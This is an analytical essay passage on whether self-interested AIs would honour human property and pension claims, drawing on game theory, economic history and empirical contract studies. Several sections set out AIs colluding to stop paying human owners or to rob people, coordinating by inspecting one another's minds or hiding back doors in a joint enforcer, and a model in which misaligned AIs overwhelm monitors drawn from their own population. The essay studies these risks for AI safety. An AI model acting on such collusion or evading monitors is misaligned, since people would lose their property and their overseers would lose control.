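If both AIs ignored the owners and kept trading with each other, each would get 10 a year instead of 9. Neither could safely stop paying alone, but a single exchange of messages might be enough for them to stop together.

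In 1987 the economists Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston proposed a test for this weakness. An arrangement is coalition-proof if no group of its members could gain by abandoning it together. The group's new plan counts only if its own members would stick to it, since otherwise it doesn't threaten the arrangement. The AIs would stick to their plan, because neither could gain by refusing to trade with the other. The payments to the owners therefore fail the test, however patient the AIs are.

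The threat to stop trading is also weak because, once one AI has missed a payment, both would rather forgive it and keep trading than lose 10 a year each. In 1989 Farrell and Maskin studied agreements that survive such renegotiation. In their basic test, an agreement fails if there is a situation in which all the parties would prefer to switch to what it prescribes in another situation. An agreement to end trade for good after a missed payment fails this test, because everyone would prefer to go back to trading.

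A different punishment can deter missed payments without giving the other AI a reason to forgive the offender. Suppose the AI that missed a payment has to trade on worse terms for a year, so that it gains 5 and the other AI gains 15. After paying the owners, the offender gets 4 that year instead of 9. Missing a payment saves it 1 now and loses it 5 a year later, so it will keep paying the owners if the discount factor δ is at least 0.2. The other AI gets 14 instead of 9 during the punishment, so it is better off carrying it out.

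The AIs can therefore solve the problem of forgiveness, but they can still agree among themselves to stop honoring the owners' claims. Farrell and Maskin's test requires the owners to agree to any change, and they would never agree to this one. In practice the AIs don't need their agreement, so coalition-proofness is the relevant test.

### What a community of AIs would need to know

Two AIs can each easily check whether the other has paid. But in an economy of thousands of AIs, an AI would often deal with strangers, and it would need to know which ones rob people before it could shun them.

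The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that strangers can keep one another honest in two ways. In the first, traders know nothing about anyone else's past. Whoever meets a cheat starts cheating too, so a single betrayal eventually ruins trade for everyone, including the trader who began it. Fear of this can keep patient traders honest. But the cheating starts to spread when a victim cheats the next partner, and the retired owners have no partners to cheat, so an unpaid pension would never set it off.

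In Kandori's other method, each trader carries a label, like a credit rating, that shows whether it is in good standing. Traders who ignore a partner's label lose their own good standing. This could protect pensioners if failing to pay them changed an AI's label. Someone would have to keep the record, check people's complaints, and prevent an AI from getting a clean label by moving its business to a fresh copy of itself.

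The economic historian Avner Greif (1993) studied a similar problem among the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean who relied on agents in distant ports. The traders shared news of agents' conduct in letters, and in Greif's account none of them would hire an agent who had cheated another trader. Each merchant had a selfish reason to refuse. A known cheat had little chance of being hired again, so he had little to lose by cheating his next employer, who would have had to pay him more to keep him honest. Other historians, notably Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), dispute this account and argue that the traders also used the courts.

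Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) asked how foreign merchants protected themselves from rulers who might rob them. When many merchants visit a town, its ruler loses very little if one stays away, so a single victim's threat to leave does little to deter him. A boycott by everyone would work, but the ruler can offer special terms to those who break it. Merchant guilds solved this by punishing members who kept trading during a boycott. German merchants, for example, moved their business from Bruges to nearby Aardenburg in 1280.

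A single merchant was thus protected even though the ruler hardly needed him. People would need an AI equivalent of a guild to protect them in a similar way. But the medieval guilds protected their own members, who all faced the same danger and all brought some trade. An AI guild would gain nothing by admitting human pensioners, unless its members thought that robbing pensioners would put AIs in danger too.

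The AIs would also have to agree on what counts as robbery. If a storm closes the harbour and the AI pays the owners only half the rent, some AIs may see this as a breach and others as a fair reduction. An AI that stops trading with it in protest might then look like the offender to those that thought the reduction was fair.

### The case that AIs need secure property

The best argument that AIs would protect people's property is that the AIs need secure property themselves. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compared living among vastly more capable robots with choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care mostly about whether the country respects property and has affordable things to buy. Hanson argued that if robots used the same law among themselves as with people, people could live comfortably on what they owned, and it would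 matter much less whether the robots shared human values.

The essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI* takes up Hanson's claim and explains why such a law might hold. It treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Plotters who want to rob a minority have to simultaneously win over members who hold most of the group's power, and anyone they approach may report them.

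Suppose a plotter among 100 equally strong AIs has to recruit 50 others, each of which has a 5% chance of reporting the plot. The chance that nobody reports it is only about 8%. If three AIs held most of the power, the plotter would have to recruit only two others, and that chance would be about 90%. Many copies of one model would offer less protection than the same number of different models, since the copies might all respond to the plotter in the same way.

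Even AIs that could easily organise to rob a minority might decide against it. The robbery would leave them in a smaller group, and each would have more reason to expect the others to do it again. An AI that wasn't sure of staying in the majority could lose more in a later robbery than it had gained from the first.

The essay concedes that compassion also restrains people. Most people wouldn't want to rob left-handed people even if the law allowed it, so the safety of left-handed people today is poor evidence of what law can do.

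Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* develops the argument about precedent furthest. Non-federal property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and could easily defeat Alaska in a war. Assadi accepts that they don't partly because Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason is that a total seizure would make everyone else fear for their own property. People would then work and invest less, leaving less for those who seized the property to buy with it.

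On this account, AIs don't need to like people, share their values or even trade with them to enforce human claims. Assadi applies the argument to people who live entirely on rents and investments. The argument also covers an AI that wants only paperclips, as long as it can't defeat all the other AIs by itself and has savings it would lose if the property system broke down.

Assadi cites War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt between 1918 and 1921 to take over industry and end private trade, as historical evidence. Assadi told Filan in the interview that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't account for the whole collapse.

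Filan raised a larger difficulty. Robbing Alaskans and Russian peasants discouraged work that others needed, but people who produce nothing have no work to withhold. AIs could protect everyone who still did something useful and take the property of those who didn't. Assadi's main answer is that AIs may expect to become obsolete themselves, which would give them a reason to protect people who are no longer useful. Without that expectation, the argument depends on whether AIs that rob people would start to fear one another.

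### How much risk the AIs would accept

The harbour example shows how strong that fear has to be. Suppose that if the two AIs drop the owners, each has a chance r of losing all its trade, either because other AIs punish the breach or because trust among the AIs breaks down. Dropping the owners is worth it only if (1 − r) × 10 is more than 9, so r has to be below 10%.

The same calculation works for claims of other sizes.

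| AI's yearly income if it honours human claims | Its income if it ignores them | Highest risk of losing everything that it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 10 | 1% |
| 9 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 90% |

Precedent protects small human claims far better than large ones. If the claims take 1% of an AI's income, even a slight worry about what would follow from robbing people is enough to deter the AI. But if people own nearly everything, as they would at the start of an AI economy, the AIs might accept a very high risk to take it.

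The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects people's share of wealth to fall even if everyone obeys the law. New companies capture much of the growth in a changing economy, and AIs would run them. If existing owners lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, they hold about 37% of the economy after a hundred rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners today probably keep less than half of the new value. If their share halved in each round, it would fall below 1% after seven rounds. People might be richer than they are today, but Millidge stresses that they would lose power. By the calculation above, their smaller share would also make them less tempting to rob.

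An AI would also accept more risk if the damage came later. If trust among the AIs would break down only twenty years after the robbery, an AI with δ = 0.95 would accept a risk of up to 28%, instead of 10%. At δ = 0.99 it would accept about 12%. A patient AI is therefore safer for humans here, because it gives more weight to distant damage.

### Whether people are an easy exception

AIs might be able to rob people without any such damage. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* argues that an AI that robbed people wouldn't seem like a thief to other AIs, just as a farmer who takes eggs from a hen doesn't seem like a thief to other people. Human societies have long protected property without letting animals own any. AIs could likewise respect one another's property and ignore everyone else's.

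Greif's account of the Maghribi traders suggests that whether other AIs would enforce human claims depends on what they expect of one another. If AIs refused to deal with any AI that had robbed people, a robber would have little trade left to lose by cheating other AIs, so they would be right to distrust it. If none of them refused, a robber would have as much to lose by cheating them as any other AI, so they could safely trade with it. Whether AIs expected one another to shun robbers or to trade with them, the expectation would prove correct once enough of them held it.

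A clear dividing line makes the second expectation more likely. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that if everyone can see the line, AIs on one side can act together without discussing it, so nobody has a plot to report. If no other line is as clear, they can also treat the robbery as a special case that won't be repeated. The dispute therefore depends on whether AIs could easily agree to make an exception at the line between people and AIs.

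Robbing people would also leave the balance of power among the AIs unchanged. Suppose four equally strong AIs each own property worth 1, and robbers destroy half of whatever they seize. Three AIs could rob the fourth, but two of them could then rob the third. If each of the three is equally likely to be the next victim, each would end up with about 0.97 on average, less than the 1 it has now, so they leave the fourth alone. Now suppose all four rob people who own property worth 1 altogether. Each AI ends up with 1.125. There are still four equally strong AIs, so the fear of being robbed next still deters any three from robbing the fourth. Robbing people could endanger the AIs only if their expectations of one another changed.

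If Anyone Builds It adds that AIs may be able to inspect one another's minds. An AI could then check that another would rob people but not AIs, instead of guessing from its past behaviour. Two AIs could also build a third that both trusted to represent them. People couldn't join such deals, because they would be no better at judging an AI's design than at judging its promises.

Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate this well. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and an AI that helped build a joint enforcer could hide a back door in it. Assadi also points out that a man selling ice cream on a beach is much worse at organising than Amazon, yet Amazon doesn't take his stall. That comparison is weaker, because the man is protected by a state that Amazon can't overpower. Experiments can partly settle how well AI agents coordinate in practice, and a later section covers what researchers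 have observed.

Assadi also asks why AIs would unite against people in particular. AIs will differ from one another, and many may work alongside people in organisations, so a coalition of some people and some AIs might be as natural as one of all AIs. Assadi expects this if AIs enter the economy gradually, and thinks AIs are more likely to rob people if a distinct and very powerful society of AIs suddenly meets a human one. Denying AIs rights would deepen the division between AIs and people by giving every AI the same grievance.

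The argument fails if one AI can overpower everyone else, because that AI wouldn't need anyone's trust. Assadi put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5–10%, partly because researchers couldn't build many new chips during it. *If Anyone Builds It* treats a single dominant AI as much harder to rule out, and adds that several AIs might merge or build a joint successor.

Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that robbing the rich would not damage an economy in which AIs do all the work. Today, a state that confiscates companies discourages the people who run them. In the future Borretti describes, rich people own only claims on the profits. A government at war could cancel those claims overnight, and the same AIs would keep making the same missiles. Borretti compares the AIs to bees that go back to work after the beekeeper has taken the honey.

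This is a good reply to anyone who expects shares in an AI company to keep them safe forever. But Borretti's AIs are obedient and own nothing, so they have no reason to care who holds the shares. Assadi's AIs have savings, and they might invest less after seeing a government cancel other shareholders' claims. Whether confiscation would hurt output therefore depends on whether AIs own property and work partly to keep it.

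AIs could also take people's property without announcing an exception to property rights. They might introduce a land tax that all AIs but few people could afford. The tax would apply to everyone, so AIs would have less reason to see it as a threat to their own property. The poorest AIs might resist it, but only if it was high enough to hurt them too. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* accepts that a majority can easily take things from a minority under the guise of justice, but predicts that the need to appear just would limit the losses.

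If the line between people and AIs is the main danger, people can try to blur it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends a wide variety of robots and of human-robot mixtures, along with trade and friendship between people and robots. It warns strongly against giving people and robots separate laws. *Chalmers Reply #2* repeats similar advice Hanson gave in 2010, which was to make the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent and to have both groups rely on the same institutions to keep the peace.

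This advice conflicts with the special limits that Salib and Goldstein would place on AIs' rights. Those limits might stop an AI from becoming strong enough to rob anyone, but they would also write the difference between people and AIs into the law.

For now, the line between people and AIs is very clear, because people can own property and AIs can't. Property rights for AIs would remove that difference but leave others, such as AIs' ability to inspect one another's minds. The argument from precedent is therefore strongest in an economy with many unequal AIs, where none dominates and people own only a small part of the wealth. Even there, precedent protects people less than it protects the AIs, which can also defend themselves.

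### When AIs police one another

Some AIs might enforce human claims because they care about people, but they would have to keep up with AIs that don't. Suppose two AIs start out equal and reinvest everything they keep. The first pays people and grows by 9% a year, while the second pays nothing and grows by 10%. After a century, the second is about two and a half times as large as the first.

Mohseni proves that a single AI that cares too little about people can be enough to do them serious harm. In the model, several AIs can give resources to people, and each AI grows in proportion to what it keeps. An AI that cares about people benefits from the others' gifts as well as its own, so it would rather let the others give. The AIs that care most do the giving and grow more slowly. If even one AI with some resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to a level that supports no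 better than their pre-AI standard of living.

Punishing the AIs that leave people nothing could prevent this. In another of Mohseni's results, aligned AIs leave people a share x_a of their resources and misaligned AIs leave them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. The misaligned AIs spread if σq, the share they lose on average, is less than x_a.

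Now suppose the monitors come from the AI population, and only aligned AIs do the job properly. If a fraction z of the AIs is misaligned, the chance of catching one falls from q₀ to q₀(1 − z). The two kinds of AI then grow equally fast when

z = 1 − x_a/(σq₀).

If aligned AIs leave people 5%, monitors take half of an offender's resources, and the initial chance of catching one is 40%, this tipping point is 1 − 0.05/(0.5 × 0.4), or 75%.

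| Misaligned share of AIs | Chance of catching a misaligned AI | What a misaligned AI keeps on average | What an aligned AI keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| 50% | 20% | 90% | 95% |
| 75% | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 4% | 98% | 95% |

Below 75%, the misaligned AIs shrink as a share of the population until they die out. Above 75%, they grow faster than the aligned AIs, which leaves fewer honest monitors and lets the misaligned AIs grow faster still. Enforcement then collapses without anyone deciding to abandon it.

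The 75% tipping point depends heavily on the other numbers. If the initial chance of catching an offender is 20%, the tipping point falls to 50%. At 10%, it falls to zero, so even a few misaligned AIs can take over. Mohseni expects detection to become harder as AIs become more capable. More generous AIs are also easier to displace, since they give up more. If they leave people 15% instead of 5%, and the other numbers stay as in the table, the tipping point is 25%.

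The model also assumes that misaligned AIs spread gradually. A software update that changed the goals of most AIs at once could carry the population past the tipping point in a day.

Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. If outsiders caught 40% of misaligned AIs regardless of how many there were, those AIs would always keep less than the aligned ones and would die out whatever their starting share. But the outsiders would have to detect misconduct by very capable AIs and take away half their resources, and people who could do that would still have a great deal of leverage.

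## Conventions that protect those who cannot contribute

Human societies feed and protect many people who can neither contribute nor retaliate, such as newborn babies and people with advanced dementia. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether self-interest alone can sustain the rules that protect these people, and economists have studied the related question of why workers pay pensions to retirees. If self-interest alone can sustain such rules among people, it might sustain similar rules among AIs.

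### Hume's powerless creatures

In the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures who live among people but are so weak in body and mind that they can never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". *Hume on Resentment* points out that such creatures could still obey orders and hand over their possessions. But people could take the creatures' work and goods by force, and so would gain nothing by dealing with them fairly.

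Hume concluded that people would be "bound by the laws of humanity" to treat the creatures gently, but that they would not be restrained by justice and the creatures could own nothing. He thought that rules of property arise because everyone gains when everyone keeps them, and that the stronger side would gain nothing in this case.

Hume was uneasy that European settlers in the Americas had been tempted to see the native peoples as creatures of this kind, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, the economist Robert Sugden (2019) finds it hard to tell on what grounds Hume could call the settlers' conduct unjust as well as inhumane.

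David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) bases morality on mutual advantage, defining moral rules as those that rational people would accept because each of them gains. Gauthier acknowledged that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". The philosopher Peter Vallentyne, quoted in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022), explains that these groups offer nothing that others couldn't get without their agreement. Gauthier told readers who found this repugnant to trust the theory over their intuitions.

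The philosopher Brian Barry (1989), in *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, objects that a bargain for mutual advantage differs from a rule that an impartial judge could accept. Impartial rules can protect those who cannot keep rules themselves, such as young children. The title refers to a thought experiment in which representatives of every species negotiate aboard the ark without knowing their own species.

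Yet Barry thinks Hume's account explains very well when moral rules work in practice. It explains the killing and enslaving of defeated enemies, the near extermination of native peoples in North America and Australia, and the treatment of animals. People who depended on AIs would have reason to worry about this concession. Barry's impartial judge would condemn AIs that let people starve, but the verdict would restrain only AIs that cared about it.

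### The provider-recipient game

Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, argues that self-interest can protect the helpless, and that critics who deny this assume only those who can and do contribute are owed a share of the benefits. Vanderschraaf drops this requirement and gives an example of a community that can sustain a more generous rule.

*Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) gives the example of a game with no fixed end. In each round, the members of a community are paired and given roles at random. A provider produces something, such as a meal, and offers part of it to a recipient. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the whole meal. An inactive recipient can do neither and gets whatever the provider gives. Most members play every role at some time, but some are always inactive.

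Members must offer half to any innocent partner, and those who offer less become guilty. Providers then give a guilty member nothing, and when the guilty member is the one providing, active recipients destroy the meal, however generous the offer. People who are always inactive never make an offer, so they stay innocent. A provider who refuses to share with one of them gains half a meal once and loses meals in later rounds. Because the helpless partner can't punish the provider, the convention relies on third-party enforcement by later partners.

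Sharing doesn't produce more food, so everyone can gain from it only if half a meal is worth more to a hungry person than to someone who has already eaten the other half. The rule therefore works like insurance against being inactive.

Vanderschraaf also considered someone who, when providing, only meets inactive partners. This person still does better if everyone shares with the inactive, provided they are inactive more than 29.29% of the time. The same figure results if the benefit of food is proportional to the square root of the amount and the person is always either providing or inactive. Half a meal then gives about 71% of the benefit of a whole one. Sharing therefore loses the person about 29% of a whole meal's benefit when they provide and gains them about 71% when they are inactive, so they gain overall if they are inactive more than about 29% of the time.

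### Why contributors might drop the helpless

Eriksson objects that contributors would do even better by insuring only one another. Sugden's simpler version of the game shows how much better they would do. It is based on a custom of some British working-class communities before the welfare state. In each period one member of a group falls sick, and the others decide whether to give to a collection. Members who refuse lose their good standing, and with it their right to receive help, until they contribute again. Sugden then adds a few vulnerable members, who fall sick as often as the others but can never contribute. Under the rule, they are always in good standing.

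Suppose the group has ten members, one of them falls sick each year, and a contribution of 1 is worth 3 to the sick member.

| Vulnerable members | Contributor's average yearly gain if the group helps everyone | Gain if it helps only contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

With two vulnerable members, a scheme that helps everyone is much better for contributors than no scheme, and it is self-enforcing. A contributor who refuses to help a vulnerable member saves 1, but then has a one-in-ten chance of falling sick the next year and missing help worth 21, an expected loss of 2.1. A discount factor δ of 0.48 is therefore enough to keep the contributor helping. But a scheme that excludes the vulnerable is also self-enforcing, and each contributor gains 0.2 more from it. The scheme that helps everyone is therefore not coalition-proof,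 because the contributors would all gain by switching together.

The punishments in Vanderschraaf's game explain how sharing could last. Eriksson notes that they don't explain why contributors would set up that system instead of a narrower one. If contributors couldn't tell who was permanently inactive, they would have to help everyone or no one, and helping everyone would usually be better. In practice they usually can tell, and AIs could tell people from AIs even more easily.

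Several philosophers have answered that everyone contributes something, if only by trusting others, loving them or obeying the law. Eriksson doubts that self-interested contributors would give enough in return for any of these. For example, they would have no reason to reward a promise to obey the law from someone too weak to do damage, and an agreement to leave one another in peace doesn't provide anyone with food. A society could spend money on ramps or rehabilitation so that more people could work, but self-interested contributors would do this only if they got back more than they spent.

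Van Schoelandt separates three complaints about mutual advantage: that it can't protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf answers the first with his game. Van Schoelandt concedes the second, but suggests that a guarantee may be too much to demand, and leaves the third to future research. Vanderschraaf worries instead that the theory includes too much, because without the contribution requirement its rules might have to protect embryos and some animals. A theory that allows protection for all of these can also allow it for people in an AI economy, but it gives AIs no particular reason to protect them.

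### How a rule can outgrow its origin

Sugden doesn't think the generous scheme is mutually advantageous either, since two farmers would never agree to help each other with the harvest if one of them could never help. But a scheme that starts among contributors may spread to people who can't contribute. Hume observed that a general rule "reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose". "Everyone who is not sick should contribute" can easily become "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". The members may also think it inhumane to turn away people who can't meet the entry requirement through no fault of their own. Once they adopt the wider rule, each has a selfish reason to follow it, and they come to see following it as a duty.

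A little care at the start could therefore have a lasting effect. In the example, founders who care slightly about two vulnerable members might each accept a loss of 0.2 a year. A later member who doesn't care would still contribute, because refusing would bring an expected loss of 2.1. If AIs adopted such a rule, a few uncaring newcomers wouldn't endanger people, although an uncaring majority could change the rule. Sugden's account also relies on human sympathy and resentment, and AIs might not have either.

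Assadi describes hunter-gatherers who enforced sharing by ridiculing and shunning skilled hunters who shared too little, and sometimes by ambushing and murdering them. But the skilled hunters could expect to be injured or old one day and to need meat from others.

### Pensions without a court

Van Schoelandt notes that hardly any society holds that people lose their claims to justice when they fall asleep. Sleepers can't contribute or retaliate, but they will be able to do both when they wake up. Retired people don't return to work, so whoever pays their pensions needs a reason other than the work they will do later.

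Economists study such conventions with overlapping-generations models, in which workers and retired people live at the same time and new workers keep arriving. In a Hungarian article on transfers between generations, Szabó traces these models to a 1958 paper by Paul Samuelson, perhaps the most cited work on pensions.

Suppose each person works for one period and is retired for the next. Workers pay 1 each to the retired, but give nothing to anyone who wrongly refused to pay when it was their turn. A worker who pays gives up 1 now and later receives a pension worth b, so paying is worthwhile if

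δb ≥ 1.

The pension's value, b, can be more than 1 because retired people have little else to live on, or because the next generation is larger or richer. If income doubles with each generation and everyone pays the same share of it, b is 2 even if retired people value money no more than workers do.

The minimum b also rises with the wait between giving and receiving. With a yearly discount factor of 0.98 and a thirty-year wait, δ is about 0.55, so b must be at least 1.83. With a two-year wait, b only has to be at least 1.04.

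Retired people get paid in this model although they contribute nothing and can't hurt anyone. The agreement allows them to be selfish, and workers pay them because the next generation would otherwise withhold the workers' own pensions. In *Charity*, Hammond (1975) asked whether giving comes from altruism or from "cooperative egoism", and pensions of this kind would be the latter. In a passage that yyasuda (2005) quotes on a blog, the economist David Pearce explains that the young cooperate because they would otherwise lose the benefits of cooperation for the rest of their lives.

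Everyone in the model has a known last period, which would normally cause cooperation to unravel, but here cooperation can survive because the scheme itself continues indefinitely. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a folk theorem for such games. If lives are long enough and overlap for long enough, players can sustain a close approximation of any outcome that benefits them all. The theorem doesn't need full dimensionality to ensure that punishers can be rewarded without also rewarding the offender, because in Kandori's construction, as Pearce explains, the punishers wait until the offender has died before rewarding themselves.

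The same logic applies to firms and clubs that outlast their members. Cremer (1986) finds in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* that such organizations can get more cooperation from people with limited careers than a one-off game would predict, and that giving the youngest the hardest tasks can be best. Dickson and Shepsle identify several stable patterns in *Working and Shirking*. In one, members contribute until a set age and then stop. In another, they contribute nothing at first, then contribute for some years and stop, much as people pass from childhood through work to retirement.

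These schemes need good records. Suppose workers can see that a retired person once refused to pay, but not whether that was a default or a proper punishment of someone else's default. If workers withhold the pension in both cases, punishers lose their pensions just as defaulters do, so nobody will punish and everyone can safely default. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, finds that even mild gaps in what people know about the past rule out pensions unless people choose at random, and that the random schemes don't survive small variations in people's preferences. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, finds that cooperation fails in some classes of games if newcomers see only recent history. AIs could rely on much fuller records than people do, as long as they trusted whoever kept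 them.

Pensions also fail a strict test of stability, which requires that no group could do better by itself. Hendricks et al. prove in *The core of the overlapping generations model* that every possible arrangement fails this test. If nobody pays pensions, all the generations together would gain by starting them. If workers do pay, they and all later generations would gain by cutting off current retirees and starting a new scheme with today's workers as the first recipients. Public pensions have nevertheless lasted for generations, though affection and older people's votes help protect them, and governments have sometimes cut them.

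### AIs that expect to become obsolete

AI models also become obsolete. Barnett and Assadi both suggest that AIs might protect people for this reason, since an AI that robs the obsolete helps establish a practice that could ruin it later.

Robin Hanson describes a similar future for software copies of human brains, called emulations or ems. In a summary on the website of MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he predicts that all people will soon have to retire, but that they will be rich as a group. Ems will retire too, after a career that feels to them like perhaps a century, which is about five weeks of calendar time for an em running at 1,000 times human speed. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted by Econlib (2016), Hanson hopes that people will become "the retirees of this new world", protected by their social ties to ems and by the kind of shared institutions he also recommended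 in 2010. The Econlib review calls this argument much weaker than it looks.

The pension model shows that the argument from obsolescence works only if later AIs know whether an AI robbed its obsolete neighbours and would withhold support from it if it did. Otherwise, an AI could rob an obsolete neighbour and still hope for kind treatment, because one AI among thousands has little influence on how later AIs behave. If later AIs would withhold support, rapid progress helps, because an AI that expects to be obsolete in two years doesn't have to be very patient to support others now in return for support later.

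### Whether the rule would include people

Suppose δ is 0.9 and support in retirement is worth 2 to an AI. Paying 1 to retired AIs then leaves it 0.8 better off, because 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. If it also has to pay 0.3 to people, it is still 0.5 better off, so AIs could sustain a rule that covers both. But they could also sustain a rule that pays only retired AIs, and every working AI would prefer it.

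The AIs might still include people if the AIs were unsure who would count as a member later. Suppose that leaving people out raises by q the chance that later AIs will leave this AI out. The AI saves 0.3 now and loses 1.8q on average, so it does better to include people if q is at least 17%. If people's claim is only 0.01 instead of 0.3, a q of 0.6% is enough. Small claims are therefore much safer than large ones, as in the argument that robbing people sets a dangerous precedent for property.

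History gives AIs some reason for doubt. *If Anyone Builds It* observes that people didn't respect the property of dodos. Until fairly recently, they often didn't respect the property of people from other cultures either. Hume's settlers drew the line within their own species, and a later generation of AIs could likewise draw it between its own design and older ones, even if today's AIs think the natural line runs between AIs and people. The doubt would be greatest if successive generations of AI differed from one another about as much as they differed from people.

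Shared institutions could also make it harder to exclude people. If one fund supported retired AIs and people under the same rules, excluding people would mean rewriting those rules, and other members might wonder whether they would be excluded next. This protection would be weak if the fund recorded which members were human, because excluding them might take only one new condition in the software.

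People might also be much more expensive to support. Hanson expects retired ems to run more slowly, and an AI running at a thousandth of its working speed would need roughly a thousandth of the computing power. People can't reduce their need for food by slowing down like this. A rule that gave every retired member the same modest budget could therefore provide generously for AIs but leave people without enough to live on.

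Timing may give people a better chance. In any pension scheme that starts from nothing, the first retired generation receives support without having paid for it. People could be that first generation if the first working AIs earned their own later support by paying people. People could help set up the scheme and its records on those terms while they still had leverage. The first AIs would then have a selfish reason to pay, provided they expected the second generation to treat a refusal as a default. But as Hendricks et al. show, the first AIs and all their successors would gain by starting the scheme one generation later, with the first AIs as its first recipients.

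### Whether an AI needs a pension at all

The argument also assumes that an AI loses something when a newer one replaces it. A retired person wants food and a home, but the prime-hunting AI from earlier sections wants only more primes. If its successor also hunts primes, the AI would rather leave everything to the successor than keep computing power for its own retirement.

Economists model such successions as dynasties. In Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2006), *A "Super" Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games*, each player lives for a limited time but has the same preferences as a player who lives forever. A line of AIs that passed on its goals perfectly would likewise never become obsolete, however often it replaced its software, so it would have no reason to want a rule protecting the obsolete. The same is true of an AI that upgrades itself instead of handing over to a successor.

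If an AI isn't sure that its successor will share its goals, a pension has some value as insurance. Let m be the chance that the goals differ, and suppose the AI needs resources of its own only in that case. The condition for paying becomes

δmb ≥ 1.

At δ = 0.9 and b = 2, m has to be at least 56%. An AI that is more likely than not to pass on its goals therefore won't contribute, even to a scheme that excludes people. The AI must also expect further generations. If everyone knows which model will be the last, because no further improvement is possible, the scheme breaks down, as cooperation does in any game with a known last round.

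AIs would want such insurance most while companies choose which AIs succeed them, because a company may replace an AI specifically to get one with different goals. But AIs owned by companies have no income to support others. If AIs later control their own income and succession, they will be able to pay for the insurance, but by then they may have learned to pass on their goals reliably enough not to need it.

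## What happened to people, firms and animals that stopped being needed

If the theory is right, a stronger party keeps its promises only while the other side can still help or harm it. Many people, firms and animals have lost their usefulness to a stronger partner, so the theory can be checked against what happened to them. The clearest tests come from business, because researchers can often estimate how much money a party would gain by breaking a promise.

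### Firms with and without future orders

When the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) auctions a contract to build or repair a road, each bidder must name its main subcontractors. Once work begins, a subcontractor can cause delays and hold out for more money, and replacing it is expensive. Gil and Marion (2009), in *The Role of Repeated Interactions, Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational [Sub]Contracting*, studied 5,120 of these auctions to find out when a history of working together helps contractors and subcontractors.

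Contractors who had worked more often with their subcontractors submitted lower bids, perhaps because they expected less trouble. But if Caltrans had no further contracts coming up in the district within a year, past dealings had no statistically detectable effect on bids, and contracts one to two years away didn't change that.

The number of future contracts depends on which roads need work, not on how well two firms get along. Firms that work well together tend to bid low now and work together again later, so counting each pair's own future jobs would have produced the same pattern even if nobody was afraid of losing work.

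The result supports Telser's view that past conduct alone doesn't make a partner reliable, but it doesn't quite prove it. The estimated effect of past dealings fell by at least half, not to zero, and Gil and Marion observed bids rather than misconduct. They also had no data on roads built by local governments, which spent nearly as much as the state, so some pairs with no Caltrans work ahead may still have had other future work together to protect.

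Kenyan rose growers' temptation to abandon their regular buyers is easier to measure. They sell to foreign wholesalers at prices that usually stay fixed all season, or at the Dutch flower auctions, where prices jump before Valentine's Day. Courts can't easily settle whether roses arrived fresh, so growers and wholesalers have to rely on each other's interest in continuing to trade. On the website Microeconomic Insights, the economists Rocco Macchiavello and Ameet Morjaria explain that such a relationship is worth only as much as the largest gain the parties would forgo to keep it. If a grower could have made an extra $5,000 in one week by selling at auction but delivered to its regular buyer, the relationship was worth at least $5,000 to the grower.

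In *The Value of Relationships* (2015), Macchiavello and Morjaria applied this method to 189 relationships between growers and buyers. The average relationship was worth at least 1.6 weeks' revenue to the grower and 2.7 weeks' to the buyer. Both sides seemed to trade as much as these values could support. When auction prices in the peak week were 10% higher, the quantity growers sold to regular buyers was about 9% lower, so the amount at stake hardly changed.

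In January 2008, ethnic violence after a disputed election drove away about half the workers at farms in the affected regions. The growers couldn't supply everyone. Their auction sales fell by about half, but their deliveries to regular buyers fell by only about 16%, even though most of those buyers paid less than the auctions did.

During the violence, rose deliveries were higher for buyers with a longer history with the grower, up to about 500 past shipments, after which they declined with further history. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain that a newer supplier still had to prove itself, while a buyer who had received hundreds of good shipments would forgive a failure, so a long history protected the grower rather than the buyer. People who had received their pensions from an AI for thirty years might likewise be slow to react to a missed payment.

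### Coffee mills that could have delivered

A party may break a promise in bad faith or because it is unable to keep it. Blouin and Macchiavello (2019), in *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, distinguished these cases using a lender's records of 967 loans to 272 coffee mills in 24 countries. Each mill had agreed before the harvest to sell coffee to a foreign buyer, who would repay the lender on delivery. Some contracts fixed the price in advance, and others followed the world price.

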